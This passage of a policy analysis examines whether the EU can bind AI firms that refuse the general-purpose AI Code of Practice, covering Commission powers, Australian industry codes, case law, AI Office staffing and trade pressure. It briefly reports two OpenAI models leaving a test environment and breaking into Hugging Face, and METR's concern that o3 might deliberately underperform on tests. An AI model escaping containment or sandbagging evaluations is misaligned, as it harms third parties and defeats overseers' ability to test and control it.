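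Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't affect any of this, because the Code covers only models. The bans are also more specific than the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk. If Meta's assistant produced a banned image, the AI Office could establish that by looking at the image, without deciding how much testing was enough. The possible fines are also larger, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice under Article 99. Legislators originally wrote that article for national authorities, but if the same limit applies when the AI Office brings the case, Meta's maximum fine would be about €12.5 billion.

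These powers supplement the ones over models. If a chatbot identifies itself as an AI in every conversation but runs on a model that helps people attack power grids, the AI Office would have to use Articles 91 to 93 to deal with the model. These powers also do not cover everything people build with Meta's technology. If a German start-up makes a tutoring app from one of Meta's downloadable models, the German authorities supervise the app, while the AI Office remains responsible for the model.

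## Can a code be made binding on firms that refuse it?

The Commission can question a non-signatory, test its models and fine it, but it cannot hold the firm to the Code. Until July 2026 the AI Act contained a power that seemed as if it might let the Commission do so, but the Commission never used it, and the Digital Omnibus on AI removed it.

### The power the EU gave up

An online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 56* prints the old and new versions of paragraph 6 one after the other.

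| | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the result | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Formal approval | The Commission may approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union" | None |
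| Vote by member states | Yes, on the approval | None |

Under the old text, the Commission would have put its draft approval to a committee of national officials. They could have blocked it by a qualified majority, which takes at least 55 percent of the member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. Now the member states only advise, through the AI Board.

In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators said that the Commission should set harmonised conditions by implementing act only where "strictly necessary". They reasoned that a code does not need that kind of approval because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. This explains why they removed approval, but the recital does not mention general validity. They added the point about limited legal effect late, and it does not appear in the draft that governments commented on in February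 2026.

The same recital helps with the word "approved", which the Omnibus left behind in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The legislators wrote that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which supports reading "approved" in that sense. (They cited Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where they must have meant 55(2).)

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments on that draft from twenty-one governments. Only France commented on the change to Article 56(6), expressing a "strong reservation" and asking its partners to keep the old paragraph. It argued that the committee vote was the only way to guarantee member states "effective control" over measures with such far-reaching consequences, and that advice from the AI Board was no substitute. France also wrote that early involvement would reduce the risk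 of divergent interpretations and later revisions.

France was defending the governments' vote rather than a way to bind firms like Meta. In the same document, it proposed raising the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which would have exempted some models from the heavier duties.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society organisations, urged Parliament to reject the whole package because it delayed safeguards and weakened accountability. The paper does not discuss the power over codes.

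### Would general validity have bound Meta?

The Act never defined "general validity". On a broad reading, approval would have extended the Code to every provider. Some European countries do this with wage agreements, which a government can declare binding on employers that never signed them. On a narrow reading, approval would have made the Code valid throughout the EU, but only for providers that chose to join.

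The narrow reading is much more convincing. The phrase "general validity within the Union" comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, which lets the Commission give that status to an approved code of conduct. National data protection authorities approve most of those codes, so a further step is needed to make one valid across borders, but companies still choose whether to join.

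The AI Act's wording also suggests that an approved code does not bind firms that refuse it. Article 53(4) provides for firms that "do not adhere to an approved code of practice", and there could be no such firms if approval bound everyone. Recital 117 adds that providers can use alternative means of demonstrating compliance if they "choose not to rely on" codes or standards.

Even if the Commission had approved the Code in September 2025, Firm B, the non-signatory whose own staff tested its hacking model, could still have refused it. Firm B would then have filed its own account of how it met Article 55, the same paperwork it does today.

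Approval might have made a small difference. Because the member states would have voted for the Code, the Commission would have found it harder to argue later that the Code's measures were too weak, and Firm B would have found it harder to dismiss them as the opinion of thirteen experts. But the Commission probably never had the power to bind firms that refuse the Code, so the Omnibus probably did not remove it.

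### What the Commission can still do

The Act leaves the EU four ways to put more detailed rules in front of a non-signatory.

| Route | What has to happen first | Effect on a firm that refuses the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | The Commission finds the Code inadequate | It has to follow the rules |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | The Commission requests a standard, and the standards bodies write it | It can still use other adequate means |
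| Common specifications (Article 41) | The Commission requests a standard, and the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable one | It has to follow them or justify a solution at least as good |
| Amending the Act | Parliament and the Council agree | Whatever the new law provides |

#### Common rules

Article 56(9) lets the Commission write common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither condition is met, because the drafters finished the Code three weeks before the deadline and the Commission found it adequate one day before.

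Oddly, the Commission could bind Meta to detailed rules if the Code were inadequate, but it cannot because the Code is good enough. Meta's refusal to sign does not change this, since the test is whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which it can do without Meta's signature.

The Commission could still decide that the Code is inadequate. It has to keep monitoring the Code, and the 2025 date appears to limit only the first condition, so a later finding should reopen the route. Models might, for instance, develop a dangerous ability that the Code does not address. But such a finding would also take the Code away from more than twenty companies that rely on it in order to reach the few that do not. Updating the Code would be simpler, and the route would then stay closed.

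Common rules would also cover less than the Code. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2014 in *Parliament v Commission*, a case about an EU network of job centres. A rule that a provider must report a death within ten days would probably be allowed, because Article 55 already requires reports "without undue delay". A rule on board committees probably would not, because the Act imposes no duties concerning a company's internal organisation. The Code can include such measures because firms agree to them.

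#### Harmonised standards

A standard would not bind Firm B, but it would give the AI Office a detailed public benchmark and give firms that follow it a presumption of conformity. Work on standards for general-purpose models does not appear imminent. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025 that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030, because the Commission wanted feedback from the Code before starting work on standards. New technology and changes to the law could make the standards less relevant by the time they arrive.

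The standards for high-risk systems show why 2030 is plausible. The Commission requested them in May 2023. More than 1,000 experts have contributed through five working groups and the national standards bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) shows that the deadline still slipped from April 2025 to August 2026.

In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one measure, a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts. Even on that schedule, the standards would arrive about three and a half years after they were requested. If the Commission requested standards on general-purpose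 models in early 2027 and the bodies worked at the same pace, they would deliver in mid-2030.

#### Common specifications

Article 41 comes closest in the current Act to binding a firm that refuses the code, because a firm that departs from common specifications has to do at least as well by other means. If a common specification called for outside testers, Firm B would have to prove that its internal team gave at least as much assurance as outsiders would have, which is hard to prove about a team on the company's payroll.

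The conditions are strict, though. The European Commission's edition of the article lists them:

- The Commission has asked for a standard, and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights.
- The Official Journal cites no standard on the subject, and the Commission does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

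The Commission then has to inform a committee on standards, consult the Act's advisory forum and win a vote of the member states, which is no longer required for codes. If a suitable standard becomes available later, the Commission has to repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

The Commission has not taken the first step for general-purpose models, which is to request a standard. By waiting to see how the Code works, it has also postponed its best fallback. It could request a standard now with a short deadline and, if the standards bodies missed the deadline, turn the Code's main measures into common specifications. This would look like a manoeuvre, and the limits on implementing acts would still apply, but Article 41 does not rule it out.

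The Commission has been cautious about this power even for high-risk systems, where the standards were late. During an inquiry, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it would consider issuing common specifications to replace deficient standards.

#### Amending the Act

Parliament and the Council could write the Code's main measures into Articles 53 and 55, or provide that an approved code binds every provider. They can move quickly, as they did with the Omnibus, which entered into force eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But the Omnibus mostly delayed or lightened duties, and industry would much more strongly oppose a proposal to bind companies to a code they had refused.

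The Commission could make a smaller change without a new law by requiring every provider to record who tested a model and how independent the testers were. Article 53(6) lets it amend the annex that lists what technical documentation must contain, in light of technological developments. Firm B would not have to hire outside testers, but it would have to record that it had not.

### The parallel rule on labelling AI content

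The Omnibus made a similar change to Article 50(7), which concerns codes on marking and labelling AI-generated images, video, audio and text. The Commission can no longer approve those codes by implementing act, but it can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate. France objected to this change too, calling the codes a cornerstone of the response to information manipulation. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Commission published a second draft of the labelling code in March 2026 and expected the final version by June.

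The test for a labelling code is more demanding than the one for the general-purpose Code. The Commission must assess whether adherence to a labelling code is "adequate to ensure compliance" with the duties on marking and labelling. For the general-purpose Code, it only has to assess whether the text covers the duties. A code that mentioned every duty in Article 55 but required too little under each could pass this coverage test, though it would fail the adequacy test used for labelling codes.

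Article 50(7) therefore gives the Commission somewhat more room to reject a weak code and replace it with binding rules. But even a good labelling code, like the general-purpose Code, applies only to the firms that sign it.

### Australia's codes bind the whole sector

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a negotiated code can bind firms that never agreed to it. The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and app stores. Trade associations draft a code for each section, consult the public, and submit the code to the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator. The Commissioner can register it only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community.

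Once the Commissioner registers a code, it applies to every participant in that section of the industry. Companies do not sign the code, so they cannot opt out by refusing to. If a company breaks the code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply, and ignoring the direction carries a civil penalty. If the industry fails to produce a code, or produces one that the Commissioner refuses to register, she can write a binding industry standard herself. A company that breaks a standard faces a penalty even if the Commissioner has not first directed it to comply.

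| | EU Code for general-purpose AI | Australian industry code |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator accepts the code | It applies to firms that sign | It applies to the whole section of the industry |
| The regulator rejects the code | The Commission may write common rules for everyone | The Commissioner may write a standard for everyone |
| A firm refuses to take part | It shows compliance by other means | The code applies to it anyway |

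#### The codes that failed

The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, used both powers in the first round. In April 2022 she asked the industry for codes on the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. In June 2023 she accepted five codes and refused two, one covering messaging, email and online games and the other covering websites, apps and file storage. She thought neither did enough to make companies look for known child abuse material, for example in stored photos.

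She held back an eighth code, for search engines, because Microsoft and Google began adding generative AI to search after the industry had written its draft. The associations revised the code to cover AI-generated material, and she registered it that September.

The Commissioner wrote two standards to replace the two refused codes, and they took effect on 22 December 2024. Because the standards are legislative instruments, either house of the Australian Parliament could have disallowed them. Getting from the first request to binding rules for the whole industry took two years and eight months, not much faster than the European standards bodies.

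#### Generative AI

The standard for websites and apps applies directly to generative AI. One category covers services that carry a real risk of producing the prohibited material, such as "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. Providers of these services must regularly review and test their models and act on what they find. A second category covers platforms that distribute models for download. These platforms must have and enforce terms of use that forbid using the models to create the prohibited material.

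A later round of codes, which took effect in March 2026, extends the rules to AI companion chatbots that can have sexual conversations with children or encourage them to harm themselves. The rules cover any chatbot company that serves Australians, wherever it is based and whether or not it supports the code.

Australia has bound AI companies to codes about harmful content, but these codes do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. A regulator can often recognise a breach of a content code by looking at the output. Australia has not used binding codes to impose a duty as open-ended as assessing systemic risk. Even if a code made that duty binding, a regulator would still have to judge whether a company's tests were "appropriate".

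#### Penalties and enforcement

The original maximum penalties were well under A$1 million, which is small for large technology companies. An amendment that took effect in December 2024 raised the maximum for a company sixtyfold, to A$49.5 million at the rates then in force. That is far below the roughly €5.3 billion that the AI Act allows in theory for Meta, but much closer to the €70 million that the Commission's past practice suggests.

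The Commissioner first used the standard against AI services in 2025. That September she formally warned a British company whose nudify services had around 100,000 Australian visitors a month. Students had used the services to make sexual images of classmates. By late November the company had blocked Australian users. After discussions with her office, Hugging Face, the largest platform for downloadable models, changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce the risk of such misuse.

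Neither result required a fine. It helped that neither company could argue that it had never signed anything, so the regulator could go straight to whether it had complied. But the British company gave up only one mid-sized market, and it seems to have preferred leaving to complying. Leaving the EU would cost a frontier model provider much more.

The Australian method also changes how an industry bargains. A provider that dislikes the EU Code can walk away from it, but in Australia a company can influence the rules only by helping to write them. If the industry writes weak rules, it risks having the regulator impose its own, a threat that has been credible since June 2023.

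### Is it legitimate to bind firms to rules they did not accept?

Thirteen unelected experts drafted the Code, and Meta rejected it. Making it binding on Meta would turn their text into law for a company that had no vote on it. The usual reply is that a public authority first approves the text, which makes it a public rule. European courts have accepted a version of this reply, with conditions.

The oldest relevant case is *Meroni*, from 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal. An Italian steel company challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not broad discretion to make policy. The High Authority's power to refuse to approve the bodies' decisions did not make the delegation lawful.

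*Meroni* therefore makes it hard for the Commission to make the experts' text binding without reviewing its substance. Deciding how much outside testing is enough to make a model safe is a policy choice. If the Commission could only accept or reject the text as a whole, a company could argue that the experts had made that choice. The objection is much weaker if the Commission examines the substance, can change it and adopts the result as its own. The Court relaxed its approach somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets regulator ban certain trades in emergencies because the law set precise criteria. But that ruling concerned a public body, which the Code's drafters were not.

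A case from 1998 comes closer to Meta's position. Three organisations of employers and trade unions had negotiated an agreement on parental leave, and the Council made it binding across the EU. UEAPME, an association of small businesses that had not taken part in the negotiations, asked the EU's lower court to annul the measure, but the court dismissed the case. It held that where Parliament plays no part, the principle of democracy requires that the negotiators, taken together, be representative enough, and it found that they were.

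So EU law can bind a firm to a deal that others negotiated. However, the treaties expressly provide for agreements between employers and unions but not for AI codes. The AI Office also chose the Code's drafters for their independence, so they represented nobody in particular. Supporters of a binding code would have to rely on the consultation of nearly 1,000 participants and, above all, on a decision by the Commission and the member states.

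#### Standards as part of EU law

The Court has dealt more directly with private technical rules in three cases about standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective gravel under a Dublin building, it held that a harmonised standard is "part of EU law", even though a private body writes it and compliance is voluntary. The Court relied on the Commission's control of the process, from the initial request to publication in the Official Journal, which makes the case the clearest example of the argument from public approval.

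In 2022 the Court considered a law that required tobacco companies to measure cigarette emissions by a privately written method. The Court held that the method could not bind the public at large, because it was not in the Official Journal, but that it did bind the tobacco companies, which could get the text through their national standards bodies. Two years later, in *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court ordered the Commission to give two nonprofits free access to standards on toy safety, because people must be able to read the law that affects them.

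The Code would do well on this test, because anyone can read it online for free. Harmonised standards, which have much more legal force, do worse. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that the minutes of the committee writing the AI standards "cannot be shared broadly with the general public", for reasons of data protection and copyright. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to act on the transparency of the organisations that develop the standards.

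#### What approval can fix

Approval cannot fix a code that departs from the law it is meant to implement. In March 2025 several politicians who had negotiated the Act complained in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that the draft Code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which was "never the intention" of their agreement. The final Code partly addressed their complaint. But if the Commission had approved the earlier draft and made it binding, it would have given official force to a weaker version of what Parliament had voted for. Expert drafting can therefore weaken the law as well as impose duties that companies never accepted.

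Within those limits, the legitimacy objection is a reason to choose the right procedure, but it doesn't rule out binding a firm that refuses. In Australia, a public regulator makes the industry standards under criteria set by statute, and Parliament can strike them down. An EU version could require the Commission to adopt the text as its own, keep it within Articles 53 and 55, publish it in full and put it to a vote of the member states, a step France wanted to keep.

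A binding act would even let Meta go to court sooner, because a company can ask the EU courts to annul an act that directly changes its legal position. The AI Office's suggestion that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code is not such an act, so a company has to wait for a formal decision against it before a judge can consider whether the Office was asking for too much.

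## Where do the EU's powers fall short, and what else could reach a firm that refuses?

By law, the Commission has most of the powers a product regulator could want over a firm that refuses to sign the Code. To use them, it needs enough skilled staff, early notice when something goes wrong, a developer within its reach, and the willingness to upset the US government.

### A few dozen people

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in late July 2026, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The AI safety figure is close to Stan's figure of 36 for the evaluation unit and to a New York Times estimate of about 40 for the safety unit, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

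The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers, so the safety team would have 2.5 to 7.5 staff per provider. The copyright questions of August 2026 went to more than 30 companies, about one per member of the compliance team. Both teams also have other work, including the chatbots and assistants that the Digital Omnibus on AI added.

This staffing is low by Brussels standards, but not absurdly so. In early 2025 the Commission had more than 120 people enforcing the Digital Services Act against about 25 very large platforms and search engines, or roughly five for each. It compares less well with the UK, whose AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff who test models, though the institute cannot compel a company to hand one over.

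The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the expansion as already under way, but according to Soares the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and could start with cyber risks. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but a non-signatory with a second-tier model may then get little attention from the Office.

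The AI Act has no fee to fund supervision like the one in the Digital Services Act, which charges the largest platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income each year. Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025, so a similar fee in the AI Act could raise up to $30 million a year from Meta alone, enough for more than a hundred specialists at €200,000 each.

#### Borrowed experts

According to Uuk, the AI Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside evaluators and from the Scientific Panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs. The European Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support model testing.

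Many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one, or may want to. In Uuk (2026), *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposed conflict-of-interest rules that take this into account. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from industry as long as they had no current ties to a provider. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. In both periods, experts would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job with a provider.

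The final rules require a declaration of interest, which the institute had found missing from the draft, but no waiting period. An evaluator could test Firm B's model in the spring and join Firm B in the summer. The European Commission is stricter about a firm's own outside experts. If an expert who has read the unredacted file on Firm B's behalf takes a job there within three years of the investigation, the expert and the firm must both tell the Commission.

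### The news came from a blog post

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

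The Commission took a while to respond. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of both firms could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

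Any such case has to overcome the Act's exemption for research and testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Timing is also a problem because OpenAI's duties on systemic risk applied in July, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, and EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a weakness in OpenAI's risk assessment continued into August.

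#### Would a non-signatory have had to report it?

OpenAI had signed the Code, but according to Benifei, EU officials still learned of the break-in from the blog. A firm that had not signed might have had no duty to report it.

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents". The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company may not fit any of these, unless the intruder exposed personal data or a court treats stolen data or damaged servers as serious harm to property. The Code is clearer, because signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Firm B, the non-signatory with the hacking model, has made no such promise and could argue that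 the Act did not require it to report the break-in.

The easiest remedy would be for the Commission to issue guidance saying that a model's attack on someone else's systems counts as a serious incident. Guidance would not bind a court, but Firm B could hardly claim afterwards that it did not know what the AI Office expected.

#### Tips from insiders and customers

The AI Office has a channel for whistleblowers and one for complaints from companies that build on a model. It has also opened one for anyone to complain about an AI system it supervises, such as Meta's assistant. Neither complaint channel covers a company in Hugging Face's position if it does not build on the model that attacked it. The company can still write to the AI Office, but it has no formal right to complain about the model.

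Companies that build on a model may be afraid to complain about its provider. The Future of Life Institute warned that a provider could retaliate with worse access, higher prices or a cancelled contract, and asked for an explicit rule protecting the complainant's identity. The final rules do not contain one, although the Commission promises to keep what it receives through its reporting tools confidential. Both complaint channels require complainants to give the AI Office their name and contact details, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Only the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports.

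On 2 August 2026, the EU's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers began to cover reports about the AI Act. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, the Office should tell whistleblowers what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The ban helps an employee in Dublin more than one in California or Hangzhou, where EU employment law does not protect them. Most of the engineers who would know about a badly run test are based outside the EU.

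### Older models have until August 2027

Article 111 of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring a model into compliance if it was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, so that model had to comply from the start. Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and reported training it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold for systemic risk. Meta has until August 2027 to meet its duties for that model, and by then the weights will have been available to download for three years.

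The gap is smaller than it sounds, because few developers will still be selling a model from early 2025 as their best by the end of 2026, and the extra time will expire without further action.

A provider could try to claim the August 2027 deadline for a newer model, though. Under the Commission's guidelines, anything a provider does to a model after its main training run counts as part of that model's lifecycle. A firm that kept training a base model from spring 2025 and sold the result under a new name in 2026 could argue that it was still the old model and had until August 2027. The guidelines do not directly address this argument. The AI Office could prevent this by treating a large jump in a model's abilities as the start of a new model when applying the deadline.

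In an emergency, the AI Office may not have to wait for the provider's deadline to pass, because its power to evaluate a model for systemic risk does not expressly depend on that deadline.

### Developers with nothing in Europe

The Commission's powers extend to foreign companies, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but it would be hard to collect a fine from one with no office, staff or bank account in Europe. National courts in the EU must enforce the Commission's fines, but courts elsewhere generally will not.

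Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition, a total of more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024. The company has no establishment in the EU and has largely ignored the fines. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company's managers, on the theory that executives who travel may care more about a case against them personally.

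The AI Act tries to avoid this by requiring foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they release a model. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office. Mätzler, whose firm does this work, lists appointing a representative among the things the Office now expects of providers. If the provider breaks its duties, the representative has to resign and tell the Office why. This alerts the Office to the problem, but Article 101 allows fines only against providers, so the Office cannot use it to fine the representative instead.

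None of this is much of an obstacle with Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin and earns a large share of its revenue in Europe. Reach is a far bigger problem with Chinese developers and small American ones.

#### Weights that are already out

A recall works badly once thousands of people have copied a model's weights. The Commission can order the provider to stop distributing them, but it cannot get the copies back. CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of the technology industry's trade association, also warned in its comments on the procedural rules that emergency orders could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models. When Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, the order affected the company's chatbot, but the weights of its models stayed online.

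Open-weight developers also have fewer duties. If a model is free, open and below the threshold for systemic risk, its developer does not need a representative or the full documentation, though it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. For the most capable open models, the AI Office has to act before release, or most of its powers will come too late.

#### Firms that keep a model out of Europe

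A firm can also refuse by withholding its models from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models, though they could still use products that others had built with them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider. A German start-up could therefore be responsible for documenting the training of a model that Meta trained. The rule protects the market mainly by deterring such start-ups, and it puts no duty on Meta.

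Withholding a model from Europe does not keep its dangers out either. A model can attack European computers from a data centre in Texas. Only an agreement with other governments would deal with that, and so far there are just proposals. The EU has backed a plan by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed, according to Uuk's October newsletter. The three nonprofits' open letter of November also asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board.

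### Pressure from Washington

The US government treats European fines on American technology companies as a trade issue, and has done so with growing force:

- On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules aimed at American companies.
- On 25 August 2025 he threatened countries that had such rules with extra tariffs and limits on chip exports.
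- On 5 September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. It had held the decision back for several days after its own trade commissioner objected. Trump threatened a trade investigation.
- In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind that law, from entering the country.
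- In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", according to Soares.

The Commission has answered that Europe decides its own rules. In October 2026 Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing them and keep seeking an international agreement. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November that Brussels hoped to have more success after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

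The fines suggest that the pressure has mostly delayed enforcement and made it more cautious, rather than stopping it. But they all came under older laws, which had larger enforcement teams and settled procedures. A first fine under the AI Act would rest on a one-sentence duty that no court has interpreted, so it would be easier to challenge. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

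Meta has encouraged the American view. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said he would work with Trump to push back against foreign governments that go after American companies. When the Commission fined Meta that April, Kaplan said the decision amounted to a tariff. A firm that can turn a compliance dispute into a trade dispute has a reason not to sign a code that would add to the commitments the regulator can hold it to.

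Outsiders propose that the Commission remedy this by acting quickly. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four of those months have passed without a formal case.

### What industry and civil society wanted from the procedure

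Some limits on enforcement are in the rules for running a case. The Commission consulted on a draft of these rules from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's briefing, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) called the draft well structured. CCIA Europe thought it was unfair to providers and bad for security. The Future of Life Institute supported most of it but wanted more.

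| Request | Who made it | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases | CCIA Europe | At least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft |
| A way to waive the 50-page limit on that answer | CCIA Europe | No |
| A formal way to object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Yes, but the proof has to be unmistakable |
| No emergency orders before a case opens | CCIA Europe | The Commission keeps them |
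| Emergency orders during a case as well | Future of Life Institute | No |
| Published summaries of evaluations | Future of Life Institute | No |
| A right for researchers and civil society to submit evidence | Future of Life Institute | No |

CCIA Europe doubted that the Act allows emergency orders against models at all, but its best point was that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before such an order. The final text did not add one, and the Act's general right to be heard gives way in urgent cases, which are the only cases these orders are meant for. The Commission could have promised a hearing shortly after the order without losing anything.

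Its complaint about deadlines is weaker, because a provider can ask for more time and by then has usually been answering questions for months.

The two groups disagree most directly about the Commission's power to make a provider switch off logging during an evaluation. CCIA Europe objected that this conflicts with the provider's own duty to protect a dangerous model, because without logs the provider cannot tell whether the person using the weights is an evaluator or someone who stole them. The Future of Life Institute supported the power as a protection against gaming the tests.

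Both dangers are real. CCIA Europe has suggested running the tests in a controlled environment, which would probably satisfy both sides if someone other than the provider kept the logs until the evaluation ended.

The institute also wanted evaluators to test a model both with and without its safeguards and to have enough time, both of which matter for a firm like B. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, had warned in 2025 that its short test of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The final rules allow access broad enough for good testing, but they let the Commission decide in each case whether to test with and without safeguards and how much time to give evaluators.

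Another of its requests was for rules on periodic penalty payments, which the Commission could not grant because only Parliament and the Council could add them to the Act. Until they do, a rich company can weigh a single fine against the cost of complying.

### Levers outside the AI Act

Other laws and other people can put pressure on a firm that refuses the Code, though none of them was designed for this.

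| Lever | Status in December 2026 | Weakness against a firm such as Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In force | Covers services, not how a company trains a model |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of harm |
| National negligence law | In force | The victim has to prove fault |
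| New liability rules for AI | Proposal by members of the European Parliament | Not law |
| Terms in public contracts | Possible now; EU model clauses are voluntary | Meta earns its money from advertising |
| Demands from business customers | Possible now; partly mandatory from December 2027 | Most customers need the model more than Meta needs them |

#### The Digital Services Act

The Commission has already used its law on online platforms against an AI product. In January 2026 it began investigating X after X's Grok tool produced sexualised images of real people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Facebook and Instagram fall under the same law, so Meta has to assess and reduce the risks of an AI assistant it builds into them.

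The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. In an analysis summarised in Uuk's October newsletter, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers the Digital Services Act the main tool for risks from how people use ChatGPT, such as risks to elections and minors. But the Act does not regulate how developers train models, so the Commission could not use it to make Meta test a model for biological weapons risks before release. Böswald wants the two Commission teams to share their risk assessments, which would at least spare the AI Office's limited staff some duplicate requests to Meta.

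#### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer has to pay for harm that its defective software causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software.

Suppose criminals use Firm B's hacking model to shut down a hospital, and a patient suffers lasting injury because the shutdown delays an operation. The patient has to show that the product was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm. The criminals' part in causing the injury does not release Firm B from liability.

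The directive gives the patient some help. If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order Firm B to disclose its evidence, including its test logs. The court presumes that the product was defective if the firm refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

#### Could a court use the Code as a yardstick?

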